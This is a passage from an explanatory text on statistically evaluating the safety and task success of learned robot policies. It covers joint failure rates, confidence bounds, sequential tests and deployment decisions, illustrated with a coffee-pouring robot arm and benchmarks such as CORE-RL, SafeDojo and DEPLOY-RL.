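| Done unsafely | Counts | Counts | – |
| Not done, but safe | – | – | – |
| Not done and unsafe | – | Counts | – |

*SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms that follow written instructions, reports all three rates, plus the share of trials that succeed unsafely. Its main measure is safe success.

A success rate and a violation rate together don't determine how often each of the four outcomes occurs. Suppose two policies each complete 85 of 100 pours and break a constraint in 20. One has 70 safe pours, 15 unsafe pours, 10 harmless failures and 5 harmful ones, while the other has 65, 20, 15 and 0.

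A third number solves this. The joint failure rate is the share of trials that fail the task, break safety or do both, so it is 100 per cent minus the safe success rate. The share of trials that go wrong in both ways is then

$$p_{\text{both}}=p_{\text{task}}+p_{\text{safety}}-p_{\text{joint}},$$

and subtraction gives the rest. Papers could also simply print the four counts.

### An acceptance test with three failure rates

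The most detailed example so far is the test in *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, October 2026). It is designed for a buyer who receives a policy from a vendor and can't look inside it, only send it observations and see which actions come back. An episode fails if the robot misses its goal or if its total safety cost exceeds 100. The policy passes if the upper confidence bound on its joint failure rate is at most 5 per cent.

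They trained policies with PPO, TRPO (an older relative of PPO that limits how far each update can move the policy), and a Lagrangian version of each. In the three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, a four-legged ant has to walk without exceeding a speed limit, and a point-shaped robot and a car each have to reach goals while avoiding hazards. Each policy ran for 10,000 simulated episodes in every test condition.

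Without added noise, nine of the twelve policies would pass a test of the task alone, and five would pass a test of safety alone. Three would pass both separate tests, but only two pass the joint test. The two policies below show how this happens. The four counts follow from the three published rates.

| Episodes out of 10,000 | Plain TRPO on the ant | TRPO-Lagrangian on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Done safely | 12 | 9,540 |
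| Done unsafely | 9,842 | 296 |
| Not done, but safe | 10 | 160 |
| Not done and unsafe | 136 | 4 |

The ant fails its task in only 1.5 per cent of episodes but exceeds the safety budget in 99.8 per cent, so the success rate alone would make it look nearly finished.

The car's result is closer. Its upper bounds are 0.020 for task failure and 0.034 for safety failure, so it passes each test comfortably. But it almost never fails in both ways in the same episode, so its joint failure rate is nearly the sum of the two rates, and the joint bound is 0.051, just over the limit of 0.05. The measured joint rate was 0.046, so the car fails only because the bound includes a margin for chance, which GS and colleagues widened because they tested nine noise conditions.

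Whether to reject the car depends on what the buyer asked for. Two separate limits of 5 per cent allow a joint failure rate of up to 10 per cent, so a buyer who wants 95 clean runs in 100 needs the joint test, or separate limits that add up to 5 per cent. A buyer who cares mostly about hazards might well accept a car that sometimes fails to arrive. That buyer can't use the joint rate to decide, because it counts stopping short and driving through a hazard as equally bad.

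### How noise and delay change the results

Real robots have noisy sensors and slow motors, so GS and colleagues repeated the test with various disturbances. Sensor noise was the most harmful. On the point robot, random noise set to 0.05 of each sensor reading's range raised TRPO-Lagrangian's joint failure rate from 2.9 to 38.9 per cent, while the same level of noise in the actions left the rate at about 3 per cent. The ant was more sensitive to action noise, which raised its joint failure rate from 0.8 to 13.1 per cent.

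Adding sensor noise of 0.05 to the ant cut plain TRPO's safety failures from 99.8 per cent to zero but raised its task failures to 93.6 per cent. An ant that falls over early doesn't have time to speed for long enough to fail the safety test. The other three algorithms also had no safety failures under this noise. A buyer who tested only safety would therefore reject three of the four ants when their sensors were clean but accept all four when the sensors were noisy.

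In a layout mildly different from the car's training layout, plain PPO always reached its goal but broke the safety budget in 90.9 per cent of episodes. PPO-Lagrangian broke it in only 1.5 per cent, fewer than in the original layout, but failed the task in 61.6 per cent. Neither policy is fit to use, because each does very well on one measure and badly on the other.

Delay did less harm than one might expect. TRPO-Lagrangian ran on the car in twelve settings, with delays of up to five control steps and three levels of action noise. It passed in seven of the nine settings with a delay and narrowly failed in all three without one. The main text nevertheless describes this policy as unreliable under delay, which the detailed results don't support. At five steps of delay, the car earned about a fifth less reward but its task failure rate stayed at 1.6 per cent, so a yes-or-no measure of success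 would miss the loss. A good result on the car is also weak evidence about handling a full mug, where a late correction can push the coffee the wrong way.

The noise levels aren't all on the same scale. An attack that could shift the readings by up to 0.06 barely affected the point robot, even though random noise of 0.05 ruined its performance. The random noise was scaled to each reading's range, and the attack apparently wasn't. The guarantee on average reward is even less useful. A car that averaged 23 points is only guaranteed an average above −277, because the calculation allows for a very wide range of possible scores.

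Test results also depend on the safety budget. The Lagrangian policies trained with a limit of 25 on their average cost, but the test allowed each episode 100. TRPO-Lagrangian's clean record on the ant depends on that fourfold allowance. With a budget of 25 per episode, its upper bound on joint failure, averaged over the nine attack settings, was 0.80 instead of 0.03. Some of this increase is expected, since a policy that averages about 25 will exceed 25 in many episodes. The difference is still a reason to check the budget before interpreting the pass mark.

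GS and colleagues ran all of these tests in simulation and trained each algorithm only once per task, with a single random seed. Ten thousand episodes therefore provide a lot of information about one particular policy and very little about the algorithm. This is fine for a buyer, who receives one policy, but it is a poor basis for choosing TRPO-Lagrangian over PPO-Lagrangian.

### Total and safe success on a Franka arm

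*SafeDojo* (2026) reports both kinds of success on real robots. Its method improves a large pretrained robot policy inside a world model, a neural network that predicts what the camera would see after each action. One small network scores the predicted progress on the task, another estimates the chance of contact with an obstacle, and a Lagrangian method combines the two. The trained policy then runs on the robot.

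The test had five tasks on Franka arms, such as moving a bowl to a plate or putting bread in a toaster. One of these tasks used two arms. A box stood in the way each time, and a trial counted as a safe success if the robot finished the task without touching the box. Each method had 10 trials per task, so the figures below are out of 50.

| Method | Approach to safety | Completed | Completed without contact |
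|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDojo | Constraint on predicted contact | 38 | 35 |
| WoVR | None, learns in a world model | 33 | 11 |
| WMPO | None, learns in a world model | 26 | 9 |
| SafeVLA | Constrained reinforcement learning | 20 | 18 |
| PPO | None, reward only | 18 | 7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Imitates collision-free demonstrations | 10 | 5 |
| AEGIS | Safety filter on a finished policy | 9 | 8 |

WoVR ranks second on total success, far ahead of SafeVLA, but the two swap ranks on safe success because WoVR hit the box in two thirds of its successful trials. OpenVLA-OFT touched the box in half of its successes even though it learned only from clean demonstrations, a result similar to that of the air-hockey robot that imitated a careful expert.

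Two methods can also have similar numbers of safe successes but very different numbers of collisions. WoVR had 11 safe successes and AEGIS had 8, but WoVR touched the box in 22 of the trials it completed and AEGIS in one. On this evidence, AEGIS would clearly be the better choice if the box were a person's forearm. The published figures don't split the failed trials into safe and unsafe ones, so nobody can work out the full violation rates. For example, SafeDojo's 12 failures might all be harmless or all be collisions.

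*SafeDojo* advises caution because the number of trials was small. Its real-robot measure also covers only contact with the box, so a robot that dropped the bowl, picked it up again and set it on the plate would still get full marks.

In simulation, the same work also counts how many time steps the robot spends in contact. In one task with two grocery items, SafeDojo and WMPO both avoided collision in 36 per cent of episodes, but SafeDojo averaged 36 steps of contact per episode and WMPO 20. A brief touch and a long push both count as one violation, so contact duration is also worth reporting for anything that can bend or tip over.

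### What training costs

The four outcomes describe a finished policy. The learning method has costs of its own, which need separate measures.

| Measure | What it shows | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Violations during training | Harm done before the policy works | Shithil and Liu; *SLAC* |
| Human interventions | Demands on staff, and harm they prevented | Xie and colleagues, as corrections by hand |
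| Tuning runs | How often the whole process repeats | Lupu and colleagues, for runs in simulation |
| Reset and repair time | Hours in which the robot learns nothing | Lupu and colleagues, for a repair |
| Jerk and acceleration | Rough motion that wears joints and stirs liquid | Honari and colleagues, for finished policies |

Test results should report violations and interventions together. If a technician stops the arm each time it swings towards the table, the collision count will be low because of the technician rather than the method. A method with 5 collisions and 60 stops may be more dangerous than one with 15 collisions and no stops. Logs should also record emergency stops separately from corrections like those Xie and colleagues counted, because an emergency stop is a near miss, while those corrections were a planned part of how their robot learned.

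Tuning runs multiply everything else. The time a method occupies the robot is roughly

$$T=n_{\text{runs}}\big[n_{\text{ep}}(t_{\text{ep}}+t_{\text{reset}})+n_{\text{viol}}\,t_{\text{clean}}\big],$$

where $n_{\text{ep}}$ is the number of episodes in a run, $n_{\text{viol}}$ the number of violations, and the times are for one episode, one reset and one clean-up. Take 200 pours of 10 seconds with 30-second resets, and 40 spills that each need three minutes of mopping. One run takes 4.2 hours. Seven runs, the number Ramirez and colleagues needed to find a penalty weight for their network, take almost 30 hours and spill 280 mugs. A paper that describes only the last run leaves out six sevenths of that.

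*SafeDojo* shows how a method can do very well on one of these measures and less well on another. Its only data from real robots were 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, and all of its examples of collisions came from simulation, so its practice on hardware caused no violations. But the result depends heavily on the starting value of the safety multiplier. On one simulated task, safe success was 38 per cent with a starting value of 0.1, 58 per cent with 0.2 and 26 per cent with 0.6. The multiplier adjusts itself during training, but training lasts only 20 to 100 updates, too few for it to recover from a bad starting value. Somebody therefore has to search for a good one, which takes computer time but can be done in simulation without risking damage to real equipment.

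The report should also include the amount of training. Each policy that GS and colleagues tested had trained for 10 million steps, which would take more than 11 days of continuous motion on an arm that acts ten times a second.

### Measuring smooth motion

Jerk and acceleration measure how roughly the method explores during training and how gently the learned policy moves the robot afterwards. They are convenient because any arm can record them without a scale or a camera. The coffee experiment used them to show that banning spills made the arm move more smoothly.

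The catch is that jerk is hard to measure consistently. A simple estimate uses four successive position readings, $\Delta t$ seconds apart:

$$\hat{\jmath}=\frac{x_3-3x_2+3x_1-x_0}{\Delta t^3}.$$

If each reading has a random error of about 0.1 mm, the error in the jerk is about 0.4 m/s³ at 10 readings a second and about 450 m/s³ at 100, because the divisor is a thousand times smaller at the higher rate. The gentlest safe start in the earlier mug example, which builds up to 2.5 m/s² over 0.3 seconds, has a jerk of only about 8 m/s³. The faster recording would hide that jerk in noise, while the slower one could miss a short jolt. Two laboratories can compare jerk only if they use the same sampling rate and smoothing.

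Even a perfect measurement of jerk is only an indirect sign of spilling, because spilling depends on the timing of a movement as well as its size. An arm that stands still has no jerk, so it would score perfectly on smoothness without doing the task. Smoothness can help explain why one policy spills more than another, but it shouldn't count towards a pass.

### A robot that never moves

The standard objection to measuring safety on its own is that a motionless robot arm never spills or collides with anything, but it also does nothing useful. If a developer is judged only on violations, the easiest way to improve is to make the robot overly cautious.

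*MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested pretrained robot policies on 200 simulated household tasks. Before any training on the tasks, the policies looked 78 to 83 per cent safe, but many of them hardly touched anything. Among trials in which the robot engaged with an object, 30 to 54 per cent contained a violation.

Training can improve a policy without much change in its overall violation rate. After further training on safe demonstrations, a model called π0.5 engaged in 84 per cent of trials, up from 41, and its violation rate in those trials fell from 54 to 21 per cent. Multiplying these figures gives an overall violation rate of 22 per cent before the training and 18 per cent after. A safety-only test would show only this small gain, even though the robot acted twice as often and was less than half as likely to commit a violation when it did.

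Safety filters can also make a policy look safe when it rarely completes its task. Across the 16 simulated tasks on which *SafeDojo* trained its policies, AEGIS avoided collisions in 81.5 per cent of episodes, the best average of the seven methods, but it had the lowest safe success rate, 28.5 per cent. When the task was to put a white mug on a plate, it avoided every collision but never finished. It finished 40 per cent of the time when the obstacle was further from the target, so the filter wasn't simply broken. AEGIS filters a policy that never trained with it, so the theorem that a perfect filter causes no loss of performance doesn't apply here.

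One answer is to measure violations per opportunity. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) counts the times a safety rule becomes relevant, for example when the robot grasps an object, and divides the number of violations by that count. Suppose one arm begins 100 pours and spills in 20, while another freezes in 80 of 100 trials and spills in 10 of the remaining 20. The second arm looks twice as safe per trial, but it spills in half of the pours it begins, compared with a fifth for the first arm.

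The drop rate per opportunity can make a robot look safer than it is. An arm that puts the mug down and picks it up again ten times has ten opportunities to drop it, and each clean grasp lowers its rate. The café owner pays per cup of coffee, however many grasps it takes. Evaluators should therefore use the rate per opportunity for diagnosis and the rate per trial to decide whether the robot is safe enough.

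The better reply to the objection is that a test can report success and violations separately and require a pass on both. The motionless arm then fails on the task and plain TRPO fails on safety, and a good score on the other measure can't offset either failure. As the car example shows, a system that passes both may still have too many bad trials in total, in which case the operator can add a limit on joint failure.

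### When a spill is also a failed pour

Safety and task success are harder to measure separately when one event decides both. *SafeManip*, for example, has a containment rule under which any liquid the robot transfers must end up in the intended container. In a pouring task, that is nearly the same as the success criterion, so spilling half the liquid both breaks the rule and fails the task.

A separate spill rate adds information that the success rate lacks, even if every spill ruins the pour. Two arms that each complete 90 per cent of their pours can fail very differently in the other 10 per cent. One might leave the mug standing on the table, while the other might tip it over the customer.

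The rules of a test can create an overlap between safety and task success that isn't there in the task itself. Pour Coffee ends a training episode at the first violation. If a test does the same, a single spilled drop stops the arm before it can finish, so no trial can end as done but unsafe, and total success always equals safe success. Peng and colleagues' software instead records the violation and lets the robot carry on. This is clearly better with dyed water, because it shows whether the arm can recover from a dribble. After a hard knock or any contact with a person, the experimenter should still stop the arm, record the trial as not done and unsafe, and note who ended it.

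On a rig with separate scales, the measured masses can classify most trials. Suppose the order is for 200 grams, give or take 10 per cent, and more than 1 gram in the tray counts as a spill. A trial with 195 grams in the cup and 5 in the tray completes the task but is unsafe. One with 150 grams in the cup, 50 still in the mug and a dry tray fails the task but is safe. One with 120 grams in the cup and 80 in the tray is both a task failure and a safety violation. It adds one to each of those counts but only one to the joint failures, so an engineer who sums the two rates would count that trial twice.

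## How many trials a decision to deploy needs

Suppose the arm completes ten pours on the rig without a spill, a collision or an underfilled cup. Its observed failure rate is zero, but a policy that fails in one pour out of five would still complete ten clean pours about 11 per cent of the time. Before release, the operator needs to know the upper confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the results.

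### What a clean record rules out

If the arm fails with probability $p$ in each pour, and no pour affects another, the chance of $n$ clean pours in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The bound at 95 per cent confidence is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p_{\max})^n=0.05,\qquad p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If an arm completes $n$ independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$. An arm with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95 per cent of such tests. The 3 is $-\ln 0.05$, or 2.996, rounded up, and the approximation is good for more than about 30 trials.

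| Clean pours | Failure rate still possible | Time at two minutes per pour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 20 minutes |
| 20 | 13.9% | 40 minutes |
| 59 | 5.0% | 2 hours |
| 299 | 1.0% | 10 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 100 hours |

Many published experiments are in the top rows. In Abuelsamen's survey of robot hands, 39 papers give the number of real trials per condition, and the most common number is 10. Ten successes in ten trials rule out only failure rates above 26 per cent. Another 19 papers report experiments on a real robot without giving the number of trials.

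The 95 per cent confidence level and the 1 per cent limit are separate choices. GS and colleagues explain that the confidence level accounts for the uncertainty from limited testing, while the limit is how much risk the buyer accepts. They use 90 per cent confidence, which requires 45 clean trials for a 5 per cent limit. At 95 per cent confidence, the same limit requires 59.

Very low failure rates take too many trials to establish by counting. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that supporting a claim of one failure in a billion runs takes about three billion runs without a failure. By the same ratio, showing that a robot arm scalds someone at most once in 200,000 pours would take 600,000 pours without a scald, or more than two years of continuous pouring.

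The bound also assumes that the rig detects every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that a report of no side effects means little unless the reader knows how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the scales and the camera miss half of all spills, 299 clean pours support a limit of 2 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

### When some pours fail

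The Clopper-Pearson bound extends this reasoning to a record with $k$ failures. It is the failure rate at which $k$ or fewer failures in $n$ trials would have a probability of only $\delta$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,p_{\max}^{\,j}\,(1-p_{\max})^{n-j}=\delta .$$

With $\delta=0.05$ and $k=0$, this is the formula for a clean record. Statistical software usually solves it as $p_{\max}=B_{1-\delta}(k+1,\,n-k)$, where $B$ is the quantile function of the beta distribution. The usual textbook interval, which relies on a normal approximation, has zero width after a clean record, so ten clean pours would give an upper bound of zero on the failure rate.

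| Failures | Pours for a 5% limit | Pours for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

A single spill thus adds 174 pours, or almost six hours, to a test with a 1 per cent limit. Policies with failure rates only slightly below the limit need far more trials. GS and colleagues calculate that, with a 5 per cent limit and 90 per cent confidence, a policy that fails 100 times needs 2,275 trials to pass, an observed failure rate of 4.4 per cent.

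### Why 300 pours can count as ten

Both formulas require independent trials. GS and colleagues achieve this in simulation by starting every episode from a fresh random state. Gao and colleagues point out that trials on real robots are often correlated because they share a setup or an operator.

Suppose an experimenter tests ten kinds of mug with 30 pours each, and the arm completes all 300 without spilling. If the arm either always succeeds or always spills with a given kind of mug, the last 29 pours with each mug add no information. The experiment amounts to ten trials, and the arm could still fail with 26 per cent of the kinds of mug it might meet. Abuelsamen draws the same distinction for claims about unfamiliar objects. To estimate a success rate to within ten percentage points, an experimenter needs 93 different objects, and can't make up for having fewer by running more trials on each.

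Most cases are less extreme. If each session has $m$ pours and the outcomes within a session have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ pours are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten sessions of 30 pours and a correlation of 0.1, 300 pours are worth about 77, and a clean record leaves a failure rate of up to 3.8 per cent. A record without failures gives no way to estimate $\rho$. It is therefore safer to spread the pours over many days, mugs and operators than to guess a correction.

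A clean record also applies only to the mix of conditions tested. If 100 of 300 spill-free pours used a nearly full mug, the arm could still spill in 3 per cent of such pours.

### Stopping early without cheating

An experimenter whose robot arm spills once in 59 pours may want to run 34 more, because one failure in 93 would also meet a 5 per cent limit. But extending the test makes a bad policy more likely to pass. An arm that really fails in 5 per cent of pours passes the original test 4.8 per cent of the time, or 7.5 per cent if the experimenter extends the test after one failure. Allowing a further extension to 124 pours after a second failure raises this to 9.3 per cent. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, describe such extensions as a form of p-hacking, repeating an analysis until it gives the desired answer. GS and colleagues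 suggest adding trials only while a pass still looks feasible, which saves time but needs a correction for the repeated checks.

Sequential tests correct for repeated checking. A classical version keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each clean pour multiplies the score by 0.99/0.95, or 1.042, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The score is how many times more probable the record is if the failure rate is 1 per cent than if it is 5 per cent. The operator approves the policy if the score reaches 20. If the true failure rate is 5 per cent or more, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent, so the operator can check after every pour.

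A flawless arm needs 73 pours to reach a score of 20, compared with 59 pours in a fixed test, and an arm that fails once needs 113. The test saves time mainly on bad policies, because the operator can stop early. After two failures in the first ten pours, the score is about 0.06 and the operator can reasonably give up. The test still assumes that pours are independent, and the operator has to choose the two failure rates beforehand.

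Snyder and colleagues developed a sequential test of whether a new policy succeeds more often than an old one. It needed up to 32 per cent fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. The evaluator fixes the permitted error rate and the maximum number of trials in advance, and draws the starting conditions independently from the same distribution. The test could help a café decide whether an update is an improvement, but not whether the new policy spills rarely enough to deploy.

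Graded scores can reduce the number of trials further. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential tests to measures of partial progress and reports that sequential testing reduced the number of trials by 25 to 35 per cent in a set of simulated comparisons. Abuelsamen cites a case in which establishing a difference took 18 trials with a graded score and 80 with a yes-or-no score. For a pouring arm, grams spilled would be a natural graded measure. However, the average spill doesn't show how often the arm fails, so a limit on failures still requires counting them.

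### Adding simulated pours to real ones

A digital twin can run thousands of pours overnight, but its spill rate may be wrong. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) corrects the simulated rate with a small set of paired trials, in which the real robot and the simulator start from matching conditions. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\bar f_{\text{all}}+\big(\bar Y_{\text{paired}}-\bar f_{\text{paired}}\big),$$

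where $\bar f$ is a failure rate in simulation and $\bar Y$ one on the real robot. Suppose the twin spills in 2 per cent of 5,000 extra pours. In 100 paired pours, the arm spills six times and the twin three times. The estimate is 2 + 6 − 3, or 5 per cent.

The experimenter has to choose the pours for the real arm at random from the same pool as the simulated ones. If they pick the easy starting positions for the real arm, the correction will be wrong for the hard ones.

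Pairing only saves trials if the simulator fails in the same pours as the robot. According to Abuelsamen, the method saves up to a quarter of the hardware trials when the paired results agree closely, and none when they are unrelated. Pairing helps only if $Y-f$ varies less than the real outcome $Y$. Suppose the robot and the simulator each spill in 5 per cent of pours, but the simulator spills in only half of the pours where the robot does. The variance of $Y$ is then 0.0475 and that of $Y-f$ is 0.05, so the simulations make the simple estimate slightly less precise, even though the two overall spill rates match.

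Pairing helps even less with rare failures. If the arm and the twin agree in all 100 paired pours, the arm could still spill when the twin doesn't in up to 3 per cent of pours. Without further assumptions, showing that this happens in less than 1 per cent of pours takes 299 paired trials, as many as a test without the twin.

### Searching for the conditions that cause failure

Random trials often repeat easy cases. Testers can instead look for the failure boundary, the region of conditions where the policy goes from mostly succeeding to mostly failing. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, did this in simulation with a scripted controller that picks up and places objects. Kim first spread 20,000 runs evenly over conditions such as friction, mass and the number of obstacles, with half the runs on each of two robot arms. Kim then ran 10,000 more on one of the arms, a Franka Panda, in the ranges where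 success had been between 30 and 70 per cent. All 30,000 runs took less than 14 hours on one graphics processor.

The success rate on the Franka arm was 33.3 per cent in the first stage and 63.9 per cent in the second. The controller was the same, so the difference came from the choice of conditions. The success rate in a factory depends on how often each condition occurs there, so neither number is the rate to expect. A search is good for finding out that heavy, slippery objects cause failures, but an operator can't put its failure count into the Clopper-Pearson formula.

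Knowledge of the boundary reduces the number of trials only if the rest of the conditions really are safe. Suppose engineers can prove that failures happen only with nearly full mugs, which make up a share $w$ of all orders. The overall failure rate is then

$$p=w\,p_{\text{full}} ,$$

where $p_{\text{full}}$ is the failure rate with full mugs. If $w$ is 20 per cent, a limit of 1 per cent overall allows 5 per cent with full mugs, and 59 clean pours are enough instead of 299. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses this reasoning for software, where a proof about part of the input space is sometimes possible. For a robot, a simulator that found no failures with half-full mugs is not a proof.

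### Five measures that must all pass

An operator also needs a rule that turns the results into a decision. Kim's rule has five requirements, and a policy must meet all of them.

| Measure | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Successful grasps | At least 92% |
| Average time per task | At most 1.1 times the baseline |
| Collisions | None |
| Dropped objects | At most 3% |
| Missed grasps | At most 1.2 times the baseline |

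*ROBOGATE* also computes a confidence score from 0 to 100:

$$C=0.30\,\text{SR}+0.20\,\text{CT}+0.25\,\text{CC}+0.15\,\text{EC}+0.10\,\Delta_{\text{baseline}} .$$

SR, CT and CC stand for success rate, cycle time and collisions. EC probably covers edge cases, and the last term compares the policy with the baseline. This score would be a poor basis for approval. Suppose each component runs from 0 to 100 and two policies differ only in speed and collisions. The slower policy gets 50 for speed and 100 for collisions, which together contribute 35 points. The faster policy gets 80 for speed but hits something once, which lowers its collision score to 80. Its two components contribute 36 points, so it ranks higher. The collision disqualifies it under the five requirements whatever its speed, so the score is useful only for ranking policies that have already met them.

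The ban on collisions is less strict than it looks, because a short test can miss a policy that sometimes collides. *ROBOGATE*'s standard suite has 68 scenarios. A policy that collides in 1 per cent of runs has about a 50 per cent chance of completing 68 random runs without a collision, but only a 5 per cent chance of completing 299. Because a developer could improve the odds of passing by running fewer trials, the ban needs to come with a minimum number of trials.

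### Deploy, refuse or abstain

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) adds a third answer, which is to abstain when the evidence for a policy is unclear and let a conventional controller run the process. The operator first writes a deployment contract with four parts: the range of operating conditions, the highest acceptable failure rate $\varepsilon$ (5 per cent by default), a limit $\alpha$ on wrong approvals (10 per cent) and the fallback controller.

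The method works as follows:

1. A search in simulation looks for the policy's failure boundary and concentrates on conditions that are likely under the contract.
2. A neural network turns the search results into a predicted risk $\hat p$ between 0 and 1.
3. The researchers compare such predictions with the truth for a separate set of calibration policies. They run each one in fresh conditions from the contract and set $y=1$ if it fails in more than 5 per cent of them, and $y=0$ otherwise.
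4. Each calibration policy gets an error score $s=\max(0,\,y-\hat p)$. Only unsafe policies can have a score above zero, and the score is high if the network rated them as safe.
5. With $n$ calibration policies, the safety margin $q$ is the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest of these scores.

The decision on a new policy is then

$$\begin{cases}\text{deploy} & \text{if } \hat p+q\le\varepsilon,\\ \text{refuse} & \text{if } \hat p>\varepsilon,\\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

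If the method approves an unsafe policy, $\hat p$ is at most $\varepsilon-q$, so the policy's error score is at least $1-\varepsilon+q$, which is more than $q$. But a new policy from the same source as the calibration policies scores above $q$ at most 10 per cent of the time. The chance that a policy is both unsafe and approved is therefore at most 10 per cent.

Jang and colleagues tested this on two simulated industrial processes, a paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant, which is a standard benchmark. Of the policies their method approved, 4.4 per cent were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best competing method. It gave a definite answer for 88.6 per cent of policies and abstained on the rest. Abstention mattered most, and without it the rate of wrong approvals rose to 16.4 per cent. The tests didn't involve a robot. A fallback also isn't automatically safe, since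 a conventional controller of the type they use as the fallback, but without its tightened limits, had a rate of 11.2 per cent in the same comparison.

The guarantee is weaker than the 4.4 per cent suggests, because it limits the share of all policies that are both unsafe and approved. If the method approved only 20 per cent of policies and half of those were unsafe, the guarantee would still hold. An operator with an approved policy wants to know what share of approved policies are unsafe, and only the experimental result provides an estimate of that.

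### How good the risk predictor has to be

A policy can pass only if $q$ is at most 0.05, since $\hat p$ is never negative. With 500 calibration policies, $q$ is the 451st smallest error score, so at most 49 scores can be above 0.05. An unsafe policy has a score above 0.05 unless the network rated its risk at 0.95 or more. If the network rates 50 or more of the unsafe calibration policies below 0.95, no policy can pass. With 200 unsafe policies in the set, for example, the network has to rate at least 151 of them at 0.95 or more.

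This creates a problem if $\hat p$ is a prediction of the failure rate. Suppose 60 calibration policies each fail in 20 per cent of conditions, the other 440 are safe, and the network predicts every failure rate exactly. Each of the 60 then has $\hat p=0.2$ and an error score of 0.8, so $q$ is 0.8 and no policy can pass. The network has to estimate the probability that a policy's failure rate is above the 5 per cent limit, and it has to assign a probability close to 1 to the unsafe policies. The method approved some policies in the experiments, so either the network did this for those two processes or fewer than 50 of the calibration policies were unsafe.

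With fewer than 50 unsafe calibration policies, $q$ is zero and the calibration has no effect. Even a network that rated every policy as perfectly safe would then satisfy the guarantee, because fewer than 10 per cent of policies are unsafe.

The calibration also requires many simulated runs. Jang and colleagues trained about 500 policies from 18 combinations of settings, and they recommend at least 500 test conditions per policy, or 250,000 runs in total. Their search needs only 152 runs for each new policy, not counting this preparation. A laboratory with one real arm couldn't do this without a good simulator. The guarantee also requires the new policy to be a typical member of the same group, so it no longer applies if a developer trains 100 policies and submits the one with the highest score.

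### What wrong decisions cost

A policy that should have failed can spill coffee for months before anyone withdraws it. Refusing a good policy costs the developer a delay and more testing, and the café carries on with whatever it used before. If a wrong approval costs $C_D$ and a wrong refusal costs $C_R$, deployment pays off when the probability that the policy is unacceptable is below

$$\frac{C_R}{C_R+C_D} .$$

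With costs of 19,000 and 1,000 euros, the calculation gives 5 per cent. It is suitable for spills and broken cups, but injuries need a separate limit.

Even when a test has 95 per cent confidence, more than 5 per cent of the policies it approves can be bad. Suppose a company tests 100 pouring policies against a failure limit of 1 per cent and requires each to complete 299 pours without a failure. Twenty are good policies that fail in 0.1 per cent of pours, and 80 are bad policies that fail in 1 per cent. About 15 of the good policies and 4 of the bad ones pass, so roughly one approved policy in five is bad. Requiring a second set of 299 pours without a failure would reduce that share to under 2 per cent.

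The same test wrongly rejects about a quarter of the good policies, even though their failure rate is a tenth of the limit. If the company instead plans 773 pours and allows three failures, it rejects only about 1 per cent of them. The protection against bad policies stays the same, but each test takes almost 26 hours instead of 10. For a policy that takes weeks to train, the extra time is probably worth it.

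The choice of limit can matter more than the statistics. GS and colleagues tested three policies trained with TRPO-Lagrangian against several limits, using the average bound under small, bounded disturbances. All three policies pass with a limit of 10 per cent, two with 5 per cent and none with 2.5 per cent. A developer who chooses the limit after seeing such results can therefore decide which policies pass.

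The contract that Jang and colleagues propose at least puts the limit in writing before the test, but it leaves open who should set that limit. The café owner can reasonably set the limit for spilled coffee and lost time, but a regulator or standards body should set the limit for burns, since customers bear that risk. According to Kim, current standards for industrial robots offer little guidance on validating a learned policy.

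### When the policy or the mug changes

A certificate applies to one policy under one set of conditions. If the arm keeps learning after the test, the first update replaces the policy that was tested. The practical solution is to let the arm collect data, train a new version separately and test that version before release. With hand-filled mugs, each update needs another ten hours of testing to establish a 1 per cent limit. The automated rig would take about a third of that time, which makes weekly updates realistic.

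Each update also gives a bad policy another chance to pass. If a developer keeps submitting versions that fail in 1 per cent of pours, each has about a 5 per cent chance of passing, and after 14 attempts it is more likely than not that at least one has passed. To keep the total risk of passing such a version at 5 per cent over a year of weekly updates, the operator would have to require 692 pours without a failure from each version.

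Gao and colleagues add that a robot must check that a new policy fits its sensors, controller and safety filters before it switches over. If an update goes wrong, the operator has to restore the whole configuration that passed the test, not just the old network weights, because the old policy may not work with the new filter or controller. Each robot should also record which version it is running, since different versions may be in use at the same time.

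A new type of cup can invalidate a certificate even if the policy stays the same. Suppose the arm has passed with a failure limit of 1 per cent, and the café then introduces a wide cup for 10 per cent of orders. Nobody has tested the wide cup, so in the worst case the arm spills every time and the overall failure rate is 10.9 per cent. The café can test the new cup alone instead of repeating the whole test. If the arm pours 26 times without spilling, its failure rate with that cup is at most about 11 per cent, which keeps the overall rate at about 2 per cent. Since each of the two bounds can be wrong 5 per cent of the time, confidence in the combined figure is only 90 per cent.

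Jang and colleagues measured how quickly their method gets worse when conditions no longer match the contract. Wrong approvals rose from 4.4 per cent to 7.2 per cent with a 10 per cent shift, and to 19.4 per cent with a 30 per cent shift. Regular recalibration reduced the last figure to 9.2 per cent. They recommend that a method outside its validated range abstain until someone recalibrates it.

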